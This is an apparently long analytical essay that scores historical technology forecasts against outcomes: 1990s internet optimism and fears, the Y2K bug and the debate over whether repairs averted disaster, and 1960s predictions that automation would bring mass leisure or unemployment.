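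In the summer of 1995 Time ran a cover story on "cyberporn" that relied on a study by a Carnegie Mellon University student, who reported that 83.5 percent of the pictures in certain Usenet discussion groups were pornographic. Other researchers soon pointed out that those groups carried a tiny part of the internet's traffic. The panic led to the indecency law that provoked Barlow, but it produced few forecasts. Most of the alarm was about material already online, and those who feared that children would see it were right. Those who claimed that this would cause lasting damage to society never said when it would happen or how to measure it.

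Psychologists could test the fear that the internet would isolate its users. Negroponte dismissed that fear in a 1995 column, writing that children who went online seemed to gain social skills. Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon then followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first one or two years online. In "Internet Paradox" (1998), they reported that people who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, know fewer people and feel lonelier and more depressed. The changes were small. An extra hour online each week was associated with a rise of about 1 percent on the depression scale and the loss of two or three people from a social circle that averaged 66.

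The study had no control group, so it could not rule out other causes. In 2002 the same researchers published a follow-up of 208 of the participants, in which the harmful effects had mostly disappeared after about three years. They also studied 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Those who used the internet more generally had more social contact and greater well-being, though outgoing people gained and introverts tended to do worse. The internet may have become more useful for socializing as users' friends and relatives joined it. The results are evidence that the internet did not isolate people in general in those years, but it may still have harmed some users. Researchers still disagree about how smartphones have affected teenagers.

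### An electronic Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress that the country's poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Officials repeated the comparison for two decades, and in 2012 the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, still warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Most of these warnings did not specify when an attack would happen.

For the Pew survey *The Future of the Internet*, Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) surveyed 1,286 people in the fall of 2004, about half of whom had been online before 1993. They asked whether "at least one devastating attack" would hit the information infrastructure or the country's power grid within ten years. Sixty-six percent agreed, 11 percent disagreed, 7 percent challenged the statement and the rest did not answer, so nearly four in five of those who answered expected the attack.

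No cyberattack had crippled the internet or cut off America's electricity by the end of 2014, though several had serious effects on their victims. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic and made many of them unusable. The Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. In 2012 another program wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco.

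iTnews' *The terrorists are coming... In ten years!* noted at the time that the survey did not define "devastating". Some respondents doubted that any attack would cause deaths or a very long outage. The attack on Saudi Aramco might count under a looser definition, though it was hardly an attack on the network as a whole. Attacks smaller than the one forecast came after the deadline. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and in 2017 a destructive program that spread from Ukraine cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion.

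The label "possibly averted" barely fits. American regulators did respond before the deadline, approving mandatory computer security rules for the power grid in 2008. But nobody has shown that the rules stopped an attack, and the governments most able to mount one may have had no reason to.

The survey contained 14 statements, which the researchers wrote to provoke reactions. They recruited respondents by email and by asking people to forward the invitation, so the answers reflect the views of interested experts, not the whole profession. The table includes scores for seven of the 14 statements.

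| Statement about the decade to 2014 | Agreed | Result by the end of 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack on networks or the power grid | 66% | Wrong |
| More surveillance through everyday devices, and more arrests | 59% | Largely right |
| Most students spend part of the school day in virtual classes | 57% | Wrong |
| 90 percent of Americans have much faster connections at home | 52% | Wrong; about 70 percent of adults had broadband |
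| Larger social networks, which increase trust in society | 39% | Larger networks, but no increase in trust |
| Most people filter out opposing views, and politics polarizes | 32% | Polarization rose; filtering was less common |
| Most American votes cast online | 32% | Wrong |

Most of the experts were right about surveillance and right to doubt online voting, but wrong about the attack, virtual classes and home connections. The statement on social networks combined an effect of the technology with an effect on society, and many respondents correctly accepted the first and rejected the second. The cause of polarization is harder to establish. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro later found that polarization had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least.

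The experts also rated from 1 to 10 how much the internet would change various institutions. News and publishing came first, at 8.46, and religion last, at 4.69. American newspapers lost more than half their advertising revenue between 2005 and 2014, so the experts were right to rank news and publishing first.

### "The Internet? Bah!"

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer famous for catching a hacker, thought the enthusiasts were talking nonsense. In a February 1995 Newsweek column headlined "The Internet? Bah!", he predicted that the internet would change very little. "No online database will replace your daily newspaper," he wrote, and "no computer network will change the way government works." The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, which reprints the column, wrongly introduces it as a prediction of the internet's death.

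Clifford Stoll was especially scornful of online shopping. Enthusiasts promised that people would order airline tickets, reserve tables and buy from catalogs over the network. Stoll quoted Nicholas Negroponte's prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and answered, "Uh, sure." He asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month, and objected that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

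Amazon opened its online bookshop less than five months after Stoll's *Newsweek* column appeared. By 2014 Americans were making more than 6 percent of their retail purchases online, and the share is now about a sixth. Most people in rich countries get at least some of their news from the internet, and many daily newspapers have closed. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) calls the column one of the most astonishingly off-target commentaries on the early Web. Stoll later agreed that it was a "howler" and said he had been trying to counter a tide of claims that the internet would solve everybody's problems.

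His observations were accurate. He spent 15 minutes searching for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar without finding it, and fewer than 30 voters looked at the position papers one candidate for county office put online. But he treated the faults of a new system as permanent, when companies had good reason to fix them. Better search engines, secure payment and faster connections removed most of his objections within about ten years.

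On commerce and news, Stoll did worse than either extreme. Negroponte expected changes in how people find entertainment and buy books too soon, but he was right about their direction and roughly right about their size. Even those who feared the internet correctly assumed that a large part of life would come to depend on it. Stoll did better on other subjects. Stores have not become obsolete, computers have not replaced good teachers, and his description of online talk as a cacophony with "harassment, and anonymous threats" would fit much of social media. He underestimated how much would change, but he was often right to doubt that the changes would be improvements.

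Someone who saw both camps exaggerate in 1995 might reasonably have chosen Stoll's position as the sensible middle. That would have been a poor choice for a newspaper owner, because Stoll predicted that online databases would not replace daily newspapers, which later lost much of their print readership and advertising to the internet.

### How much was merely late

Both camps were arguably partly right but early. The utopians promised a connected world, and most people are now online. The pessimists warned of surveillance and lies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting phone records and internet data on a vast scale, and by 2016 foreign governments were running disinformation campaigns through social media.

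A forecast can fairly be called late rather than wrong if events have kept moving toward it. That is true of the forecasts of video-on-demand, home-working, fast connections and, more arguably, destructive attacks on infrastructure. It is not true of Negroponte's forecasts of a harmonious world and a generation without prejudice, because two further decades have brought neither any closer. Barlow's forecast of a cyberspace free of government control has become less accurate over time. China blocks thousands of foreign websites, Europe fines American technology companies billions of euros, and governments of every kind shut down local internet access during protests.

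Some outcomes matched forecasts that neither camp had made very clearly. The utopians treated universal access as a condition for their hopes rather than as the hope itself. Among the pessimists, Stoll complained about unedited data, and one anonymous expert in 2004 expected "the dissemination of drivel", but the best-known catastrophic forecasts were about a broken network rather than one that worked well and carried falsehoods to billions of people. The pessimists' clearest success was forecasting surveillance, which 59 percent of the experts expected by a specific date.

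Pelican Crossing's *A short history of the future* (2019) looks back at internet books of the 1990s and finds their arguments over encryption, copyright, privacy, censorship and crime still unsettled.

### The verdict and the shared premise

The best pair to score is "The Long Boom" of 1997 and the devastating attack that most of Pew's experts predicted in 2004, because both forecasts had dates. Both failed if read strictly, but were partly right if read leniently. Hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty while the internet spread, though more slowly and less freely than Wired promised. Hackers eventually shut off part of a power grid, though not in America and only for hours. Metcalfe's predicted collapse failed on both readings, and Barlow's and Negroponte's predictions about nations are undated.

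Unlike Drexler's followers, both camps were right that their technology would arrive, and billions of people came to use the internet. Both went wrong by expecting it to act directly on states and institutions. Barlow thought governments could not reach people online, Negroponte thought nations might dissolve, and those who feared an electronic Pearl Harbor thought a few attackers could cripple a country through its own networks.

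Governments, courts and companies learned to use the internet and changed it in the process. Most forecasters, both utopian and catastrophic, had assumed that it would weaken institutions faster than they could adapt. But courts closed Napster, police and spies searched the data that people left behind, and companies that ran parts of the network repaired the damage after attacks. When a 2004 survey asked experts how much change the internet would "bring" to institutions, one answered but objected to the premise, because institutions were also shaping and developing the internet.

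## The Y2K computer bug

The Y2K ("year 2000") bug was a fault in the way many computer programs stored dates. To save memory, programmers recorded only the last two digits of a year, so 1998 became 98. In the early 1960s, memory for one large IBM computer cost about $1 per byte, and each digit took one byte, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Few people expected the programs to still be in use in 2000.

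Suppose a bank makes a loan on July 1, 1998, to be repaid on July 1, 2005. The loan runs for 2005 − 1998 = 7 years. A program that uses two-digit years calculates 05 − 98 = −93. It might then stop, or it might drop the minus sign and charge interest for 93 years.

Some failures came before 2000 because programs often deal with future dates. For example, computers rejected credit cards that expired in 2000. The consulting firm Cap Gemini surveyed 128 large American companies and found that the share with Y2K failures rose from 7 percent in December 1997 to 37 percent in March 1998. People also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as elevators, pipelines and medical devices, because many were hard to reach or modify.

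### Predictions of recession and breakdown

Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist at Deutsche Bank, raised his estimate of the chance of a severe global recession from 30 percent to 60 percent, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. By July 1998 his estimate was 70 percent, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause ...* (1998). He thought banks might stop lending to companies whose computers seemed likely to fail, and that American output could fall by 5 percent over one or two years, starting in late 1999.

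In March 1998 Edward Yourdon, a respected writer on software engineering, wrote that New York, Chicago and other cities would "resemble Beirut in January 2000" and that the American government as people knew it would fail on the first day of that year. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who quotes the passage, adds that Yourdon softened his position in October 1999. Gary North, a Christian writer with a popular Y2K website, expected most of the world's mainframe computers to shut down or produce bad data at midnight, with terrible results throughout the industrialized world.

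Others predicted little disruption. Norvig expected disruptions to be "minimal to minor". *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, published by the U.S. Commerce Department's Economics and Statistics Administration in November 1999, predicted at most a temporary effect on American growth. Both forecasts took into account the repairs companies were making, so neither implied that the bug would have been harmless without them.

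### The cost of repairs

The research firm Gartner told a House subcommittee that repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide, according to gihyo.jp's *Pacific Connection*. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) attributes the higher figure to Gartner's assumption that organizations would check and rewrite all 575 billion lines of code in use at $1.10 a line, which comes to about $630 billion. A rival firm, Input, thought most date routines could stay as they were because programs did not use them in calculations.

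| Source | Worldwide cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 1996 | $56 billion | Forecast of repairs |
| Gartner, 1996 | $300–600 billion | Forecast of repairs |
| Capers Jones, a software researcher | Over $1.6 trillion | Forecast, including lawsuits and damages |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000 | About $200 billion | Spending by private organizations |
| Newsweek journalist | $500 billion | All spending |

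Gartner's range was therefore about right, although the price of repairs fell unexpectedly. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body set up under the United Nations, reported that analysts had expected the cost per line to pass $4 by 1998. Better software tools cut it to a few cents instead. Total spending was still high, probably because many organizations had started before the price fell and because they also replaced equipment and tested whole systems. Gartner's estimate, which was a forecast of the cost of prevention rather than of a catastrophe, may have encouraged the spending it predicted, since many managers budgeted about a dollar per line.

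### Whether Y2K was a paired forecast

There was little utopian forecasting about Y2K. Some people who organized neighborhood preparations hoped that the threat would bring communities closer together. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), an economist's study of the episode, describes writers who thought a collapse would make way for a better and simpler society. According to Religion Watch, Yourdon wrote after the date had passed that for a few people the threat had "wrought a profound and permanent change" by making them re-examine their lives. None of these people predicted that technology would remove a basic human limit.

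Believers in a "new economy" made a utopian forecast about computers at the time. They thought information technology had permanently raised economic growth, and some thought it had ended recessions. But their forecast concerned computers in general, and "The Long Boom" already represents it in the internet case, so using it here would count the same optimism twice.

Counting the hopes for a simpler society would also distort the record. Those hopes depended on a breakdown, so they were bound to fail along with the catastrophic forecast if the computers kept working. With so few cases, adding Y2K could noticeably change the rate at which both forecasts failed, for example from 60 to 67 percent if both had failed in three of five other pairs. It is better to leave Y2K out of the count of pairs and treat it as a catastrophic forecast on its own.

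### What failed in January 2000

The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists hundreds of reported problems around the world and describes none as a serious disruption. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. An American military satellite system failed at its ground station. In Italy a court's computer erased its 1999 data, and a boiler pump failure in Russia's far east left 8,900 people without heat. The committee could not verify every incident or confirm that the date change had caused each one.

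Some of the repairs caused new problems. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to prevent Y2K errors delayed bills to 20,000 utility customers by a month.

A few Y2K failures were more serious than late bills, though far less serious than the forecast breakdown of cities. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. Staff took months to notice because the program kept running and its results looked plausible.

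Gartner expected up to two-thirds of businesses in some countries to have at least one failure in a critical system, according to Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely*. Nobody can calculate the true share, because companies could hide many failures. But customers would probably have noticed if two-thirds of a country's businesses had lost a critical system, even briefly.

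Officials mostly credited the repairs. The Senate committee subtitled its report "Crisis Averted" and judged that the estimated $100 billion spent in the United States had been necessary. The British government called its preparations "an outstanding success", according to Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament.

### A warning that may have prevented its own fulfillment

John Koskinen, who coordinated the American government's Y2K work, said afterwards that if people had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". Nobody can test this claim directly because the work continued.

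Suppose one analyst thinks a country has a 90 percent chance of a serious breakdown in January 2000 without repairs and a 5 percent chance with them, while a skeptic thinks the chance is 5 percent either way. If the country makes the repairs and no serious breakdown occurs, the result doesn't favor either view, because both gave it the same probability.

A country that made no repairs would provide a much better test. The first analyst gives a quiet January there only a 10 percent chance, while the skeptic still gives it 95 percent, so a quiet January would be 9.5 times as likely if the skeptic were right. But if the country had received enough unreported outside help to lower the risk of failures to 20 percent by the first analyst's estimate, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, and the result would barely help decide between the two views.

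The comparison therefore works only if the places took different precautions but had similar computers and depended on them to a similar degree. One place's precautions must also not have protected the other, and both must have reported failures equally well. Several countries that reported few failures also provide less evidence than their number suggests if they all relied on the same repaired software.

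A warning can also help bring about what it predicts. If enough depositors had believed that banks would run out of cash, their withdrawals could have caused the shortage. The Senate committee's list includes a Philippine rural bank that declared a holiday to limit mass withdrawals.

### Italy and the small businesses

Quiggin argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. His main example is Italy, where the official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Italian repairs covered only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs were inadequate. In November 1999, a British group advised travelers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious disruption.

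Surveys had suggested that many of America's 23 million small firms were unprepared for Y2K, yet few reported trouble. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen led, explained that companies often fix problems quickly without telling anyone, and that most Y2K problems could be fixed without inconveniencing people. Quiggin concludes that small firms had successfully used "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then repairing it. He thinks most systems in large organizations could have been treated the same way, apart from a few that had to work continuously.

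Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before 2000. Many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. This was good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it does not show that critical systems would have been safe without any repairs, because organizations had often repaired those systems first.

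Quiggin attributes the spending to the way organizations assign blame. A manager who rejected a full repair program would get little credit for saving money but could face a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who spent too much could always say the program had worked. Writers such as North also made large repair programs look like a sensible middle position between their own views and "fix on failure".

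### Replies to the comparison

Officials replied that countries like Italy depended less on computers. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computers, and its systems were more closely connected than most. In *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a January 2000 news report, a deputy defense secretary admitted that American analysts had also wrongly assumed other countries used technology as Americans did. The officials' reply is convincing for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that places with old equipment should have had more two-digit dates.

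The International Y2K Cooperation Center tried to adjust for this difference with an index of spending relative to the number of automated systems in each country. It argued that the real differences were smaller than critics thought, but the index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center attributed the remaining gap partly to lower costs for countries that started late, and partly to other countries' greater dependence on computers and more visible spending.

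A stronger reply is that late starters used other people's work. By 1999 they could buy cheap, accurate repair tools and find out which equipment was safe. Multinational companies also repaired their foreign plants and helped their suppliers. Motorola, for example, helped Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support for paging and radio networks in Italy, so Italy was not an untreated case. The Senate committee also thought that observers had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999.

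Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and benefit in the same way. This is a reasonable question for a small country, but waiting would not have been a good policy for everyone, because if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools or found out which equipment was safe.

Unprepared countries also benefited from having time to repair failures. Many put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation, which kept small faults from growing. This explains why Italy did well, but it also supports Quiggin's view that much of the advance work was unnecessary. It does not justify waiting for equipment to fail when the failure could injure people before anyone could repair it.

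The last reply is that countries hid their failures. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. His committee found 32 countries that reported no incidents to the international center, although reliable news services had reported many. Countries could have hidden many accounting errors this way, but they could hardly have hidden a national power failure.

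### Evidence that would separate prevention from exaggeration

The most useful evidence would come from setting the clocks forward on unrepaired copies of important systems and recording what stopped working. Many organizations ran such tests but mostly kept the details private, and the results that became public were often less useful. Thomas (2017), who worked on Y2K programs, cites British research from 1997 in which about 5 percent of embedded systems failed Y2K tests, with much higher rates among sophisticated ones. But the International Y2K Cooperation Center found that "failure" in this equipment often meant an incorrect report for managers, not an interruption of service.

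In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the prediction to 0.001 percent, 2,000 to 3,000 times smaller. This drop is good evidence that people had exaggerated the danger, because repairing some chips would not lower the predicted failure rate so much.

The best evidence that repairs mattered comes from users of the same product who did not install them. Merchants who ignored a free update to CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. Outdated software also locked a small trucking firm in Portland out of its accounts and caused elevator and air-conditioning controls to fail in government buildings in Kazakhstan. These faults were real, but most caused financial problems or inconvenience.

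Surveys of similar companies with different levels of preparation would show how common such failures were. The Senate committee reported malfunctions at more than 15 percent of French small businesses and at about 5 percent of private British firms. Britain had campaigned harder about the bug, so its preparations might explain the difference, but the two figures cover different kinds of firms and may include different kinds of faults.

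Governments had little interest in collecting better evidence once January 2000 had passed quietly. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and published a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin's *Y2K* still found almost no serious research on whether the money had been well spent. Prevention is better documented for the ozone layer, whose chemistry scientists measured before and after governments acted.

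### The verdict

On the strict reading, the catastrophic forecast failed, because Yourdon's and North's dates passed without a breakdown. Yardeni had allowed a 30 percent chance of no severe recession, so his miss counts less against him. On January 3, 2000, he promised to say "I was wrong" if the next few days stayed smooth, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely*.

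The forecast of social collapse also fails under the lenient reading, since scattered billing errors are not a small version of social collapse. A mild American recession began in March 2001, after internet shares had crashed. Companies had bought many computers early because of Y2K, which may have deepened the later fall in technology spending, but Yardeni had predicted a recession caused by computer failures and frightened lenders.

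The label "possibly averted" fits the narrower warning that banks, companies and government offices would lose control of their records. People repaired those systems before the deadline, and users who skipped the repairs sometimes had the predicted failures. The repairs are little excuse for Yourdon, North or Yardeni, who all knew about the effort and expected it to fall short. If the repairs did prevent a disaster, all three were wrong about how well people would respond, though their warnings may have encouraged some of the work.

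People who feared a Y2K collapse and people who hoped a simpler society would follow it both assumed that small date errors would spread through connected systems faster than anyone could contain them. This was not a shared premise in the strict sense, because the two forecasts were not a true pair. When Y2K faults appeared in power and telephone networks, operators usually dealt with them before customers noticed.

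## Automation in the 1960s

In the early 1960s, American factories were installing machines that corrected their own errors, and offices were buying their first computers. Many people expected the two together to take over most work within a generation. Some looked forward to a life of leisure, and others feared mass unemployment. Unlike the Y2K forecasts, these were a true pair, because in both, machines would do the work instead of people. A writer for The Conference Board has since called the equivalent forecasts about AI "actually the same prediction" for that reason.

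### Forecasts of a short working year

The hope that technology would bring more leisure predates the computer. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times better off in a hundred years. He thought they would eventually satisfy the needs that did not depend on outdoing their neighbors, and would then prefer free time to more goods. He suggested that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work. Keynes also expected "technological unemployment", in which people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it, but he called it a temporary phase.

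Keynes was right about income. American output per person had risen sixfold by 2014, according to *Why 3-hour workdays haven't happened yet* (2014). But Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) put the average American workweek at 34 hours, more than twice the 15 hours Keynes had forecast for 2030.

Forecasters in the 1960s expected leisure sooner. *The Elusive Leisure Society* (Veal, 2009) collects many of their statements. In 1964 the physicist Dennis Gabor wrote that an Age of Leisure would arrive in the West "within one generation". He ranked it with nuclear war and overpopulation as a danger to civilization because nobody was prepared for it. In 1965 Michael Dower, who wrote about the pressure of leisure on the British countryside, predicted a basic industrial week of 30 hours by 2000.

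The most detailed figures came from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They put a full-time American's working year at about 2,000 hours and calculated that the postwar trend would cut it to between 1,700 and 1,900 by 2000. They also described two scenarios with shorter years, one of 1,600 hours and a "leisure-orientated" one of 1,100, with 218 days off. Scenarios are not normally forecasts, but they thought it "probable" that workers would again take more of their gains as free time. They gave no reason, and admitted that workers had taken very little extra leisure since the war.

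### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". Its 35 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), as they called themselves, were most concerned with "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. They made several claims about jobs:

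- Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1961, and would grow faster from then on.
- More than eight million people wanted work and had none, twice the official number.
- Private industry would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years.
- A permanent class of poor and jobless people was forming, and without radical new policies the country would face "unprecedented economic and social disorder".

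The committee also made the utopian forecast, saying it had "no question" that cybernation could abolish poverty at home and abroad. If the government guaranteed every family an income, people could give up pointless toil and spend their time teaching, learning and taking part in public life. In its view, cybernation would lead to misery or abundance depending on how the country distributed what the machines produced.

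In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the theory of self-regulating machines, warned of unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke", according to the magazine The American Interest. The economist Yale Brozen mocked such warnings in *Automation* (1966), noting that Wiener's "decade or more of ruin and despair" was already at least 17 years late.

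### The argument that demand sets employment

Both sides in the dispute over jobs used much the same arithmetic. Ben Seligman, who signed the memorandum, calculated in Commentary's *Automation and the State* that rising productivity meant the economy had to create 2.1 million new jobs a year to keep unemployment from growing, and another 1.5 million for young people starting work. An August 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books attacked the committee but gave almost identical numbers. They disagreed about whether spending could grow fast enough to create those jobs.

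Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on the subject on March 9, 1964, as Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, shows, about two weeks before the committee wrote to him. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), considered the view that machines would soon make paid employment obsolete and replied, "We dissent from this view." Its members, who included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther, explained that unemployment stays level when

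growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − decline in hours worked.

The Commission expected output per hour to rise by about 2.8 percent a year over the next decade and the labor force by 1.9 percent, while hours fell by perhaps 0.3 or 0.4 percent. Output therefore had to grow by a little over 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 percent, and the Commission calculated that another 0.4 points would have kept unemployment from rising. On this account, the high unemployment that had alarmed the committee came from a modest shortage of spending, which the government could have corrected.

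The Commission described how technology had caused hardship for particular workers and whole towns. It recommended public jobs for those who could not find other work and a minimum income for every family. It agreed with the committee more on remedies than on the diagnosis.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, also thought demand would keep people employed. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed out that after half a century of rapid technical progress, American unemployment was below 4 percent and falling. He called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

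In 1960, Simon used comparative advantage to explain why people would still be useful beside capable machines. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process ten accounts or care for two patients, while a person can process one account or care for one patient. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to care for one patient it could process five accounts, while a person could process only one. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to give them the accounts and leave the patients to people. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and walking over rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that these predictions had held up remarkably well.

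Comparative advantage implies that people would still have work, but not that the work would pay well. Wiener had already made this objection when he compared automatic machines to slaves and wrote that anyone who competes with slave labor must accept its economic conditions. If machines could also care for patients cheaply, human carers could charge no more than the machines cost.

### Unemployment from 1964 to 1969

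Average unemployment in the United States fell from 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969. Output grew by nearly 5 percent a year, faster than the Commission had said was necessary. The committee had said that private employers outside farming would create almost no jobs, but they added more than nine million. It had also said that Black unemployment could not be expected to fall substantially. The rate for nonwhite workers fell from nearly 10 percent in 1964 to 6.4 percent in 1969, although it was still about twice the white rate.

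The Vietnam War helped lower unemployment by raising government spending and drawing more young men into the armed forces. But unemployment had already fallen to about 4 percent by the end of 1965, after a large tax cut early in 1964 and before most of the war spending. It was again 4 percent in 2000, when defense took only about 3 percent of national output. Both figures count against the argument that the war merely hid the problem, which a defender could base on the committee's claim that unemployment would be several times higher without military and space programs.

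Those who emphasized demand were too confident that governments could control it. Daniel Bell, a sociologist on the Commission, said that full employment, even in peacetime, was "no problem" for a modern government willing to tax and spend as needed. In 1975 American unemployment averaged 8.5 percent while prices rose about 9 percent, and officials feared that more spending would make inflation worse.

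### Hours of work to 2000

| Working hours per year in 2000 | Hours |
|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, postwar trend | 1,700–1,900 |
| Kahn and Wiener, first scenario | 1,600 |
| Kahn and Wiener, leisure-orientated scenario | 1,100 |
| Actual average for all American workers, on different measures | About 1,750–1,850 |

The existing trend in working hours was a better guide than either scenario, though Kahn and Wiener expected hours to fall faster. Even the trend looks accurate only because the actual average includes part-time workers. *Shortage of Leisure* reports that full-time employees worked 42 to 44 hours a week from 1970 to 2000, with a small increase overall.

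Veal suggests that slower productivity growth may explain why the shorter hours never came. Kahn and Wiener seem to have assumed growth of 3 percent a year, which would have raised output per hour by about 150 percent by 2000. Output per hour actually rose by about 85 percent. But that would have been enough for the leisure-orientated scenario if pay had kept up with productivity and people had been content with their 1967 incomes. They could have earned the same amount in about 1,080 hours a year (2,000 ÷ 1.85).

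Pay did not fully keep up, and people mostly used what they gained to buy more. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had already written in 1967 that real weekly earnings in American industry had nearly doubled over the previous 30 years while the average workweek had hardly changed. He concluded that people would choose income over leisure as they grew richer, and he blamed advertising for much of that choice.

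Retired people did gain free time. According to The American Interest, a man who retired at 65 in 1960 could expect to live another 13 years, and by the late 2010s this had risen to 18.

### Which step failed

For either forecast to come true, three things had to happen:

1. Machines would become able to do most work.
2. Firms would buy the machines and reorganize production around them.
3. The labor that the machines replaced would find no other use.

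The first step took much longer than Simon and others expected. In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within 20 years. Computers in 1985 could run a payroll but could not clean a house or manage a company, and AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* lists the forecast as wrong.

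Simon's forecast of income was also too high. By the figures in his 1966 letter, average incomes would double between 1986 and 2006, but American output per person rose by a little over half. His conservative economic forecasts were still more accurate than his radical technical ones. He called himself a technical radical and an economic conservative, according to Gray (1970), a reviewer of his book on automation.

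Firms were slow to adopt even machines that worked. In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in a New Jersey factory, where it lifted red-hot door handles out of a die-casting machine. Workers were glad to be rid of the job. But labor was plentiful, and most manufacturers did not want to buy an expensive, unproven machine. In 1980 American factories employed nearly 19 million people and had only a few thousand robots.

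Evidence in the mid-1960s suggested that automation would spread slowly. The 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which found that 16 were unlikely to use computers in the next decade and only 14 could use them to control production. Studies for the Commission suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach the market, and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy.

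Both forecasts might still have come true later if the delay in these two steps had been the only problem. But the third step did not follow even in some industries where machines replaced workers quickly. Output per hour on American farms rose by 5.7 percent a year after the war, while the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Yet total US employment grew by more than a fifth between 1947 and 1965. Many of those who left the land suffered badly, especially Black workers who reached the cities as factory jobs were disappearing, but there was no general surplus of labor.

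Offices adapted more easily. A survey of 1.3 million federal employees, also cited in the 1965 essay, found that computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years. Most moved to other jobs at the same level, and at most 2 percent, or about 30 people, lost their jobs.

The third step therefore failed most clearly. But the evidence comes from machines that could do only some kinds of work, so it does not settle what would happen if machines could also do the new jobs, as some current forecasts about AI assume.

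### Both forecasts against the record

On the strict reading, both forecasts failed. The working year in 2000 was well above 1,600 hours, and Britain had not adopted Dower's 30-hour industrial week. The committee gave no exact date for mass unemployment, but its "very near future" must include the late 1960s, when unemployment fell to its lowest level in 15 years.

Both forecasts also failed on the lenient reading. Longer retirement and slightly shorter average hours fall far short of an end to the need for work. The catastrophic forecast was closest to right in manufacturing, which lost millions of jobs after 2000, partly because of automation and partly because of foreign competition. More men in their prime working years have also left the labor force. But the committee expected paid work to disappear across the whole economy, and the share of American adults with jobs rose from about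 56 percent in 1964 to 64 percent in 2000, mainly because more women took paid work.

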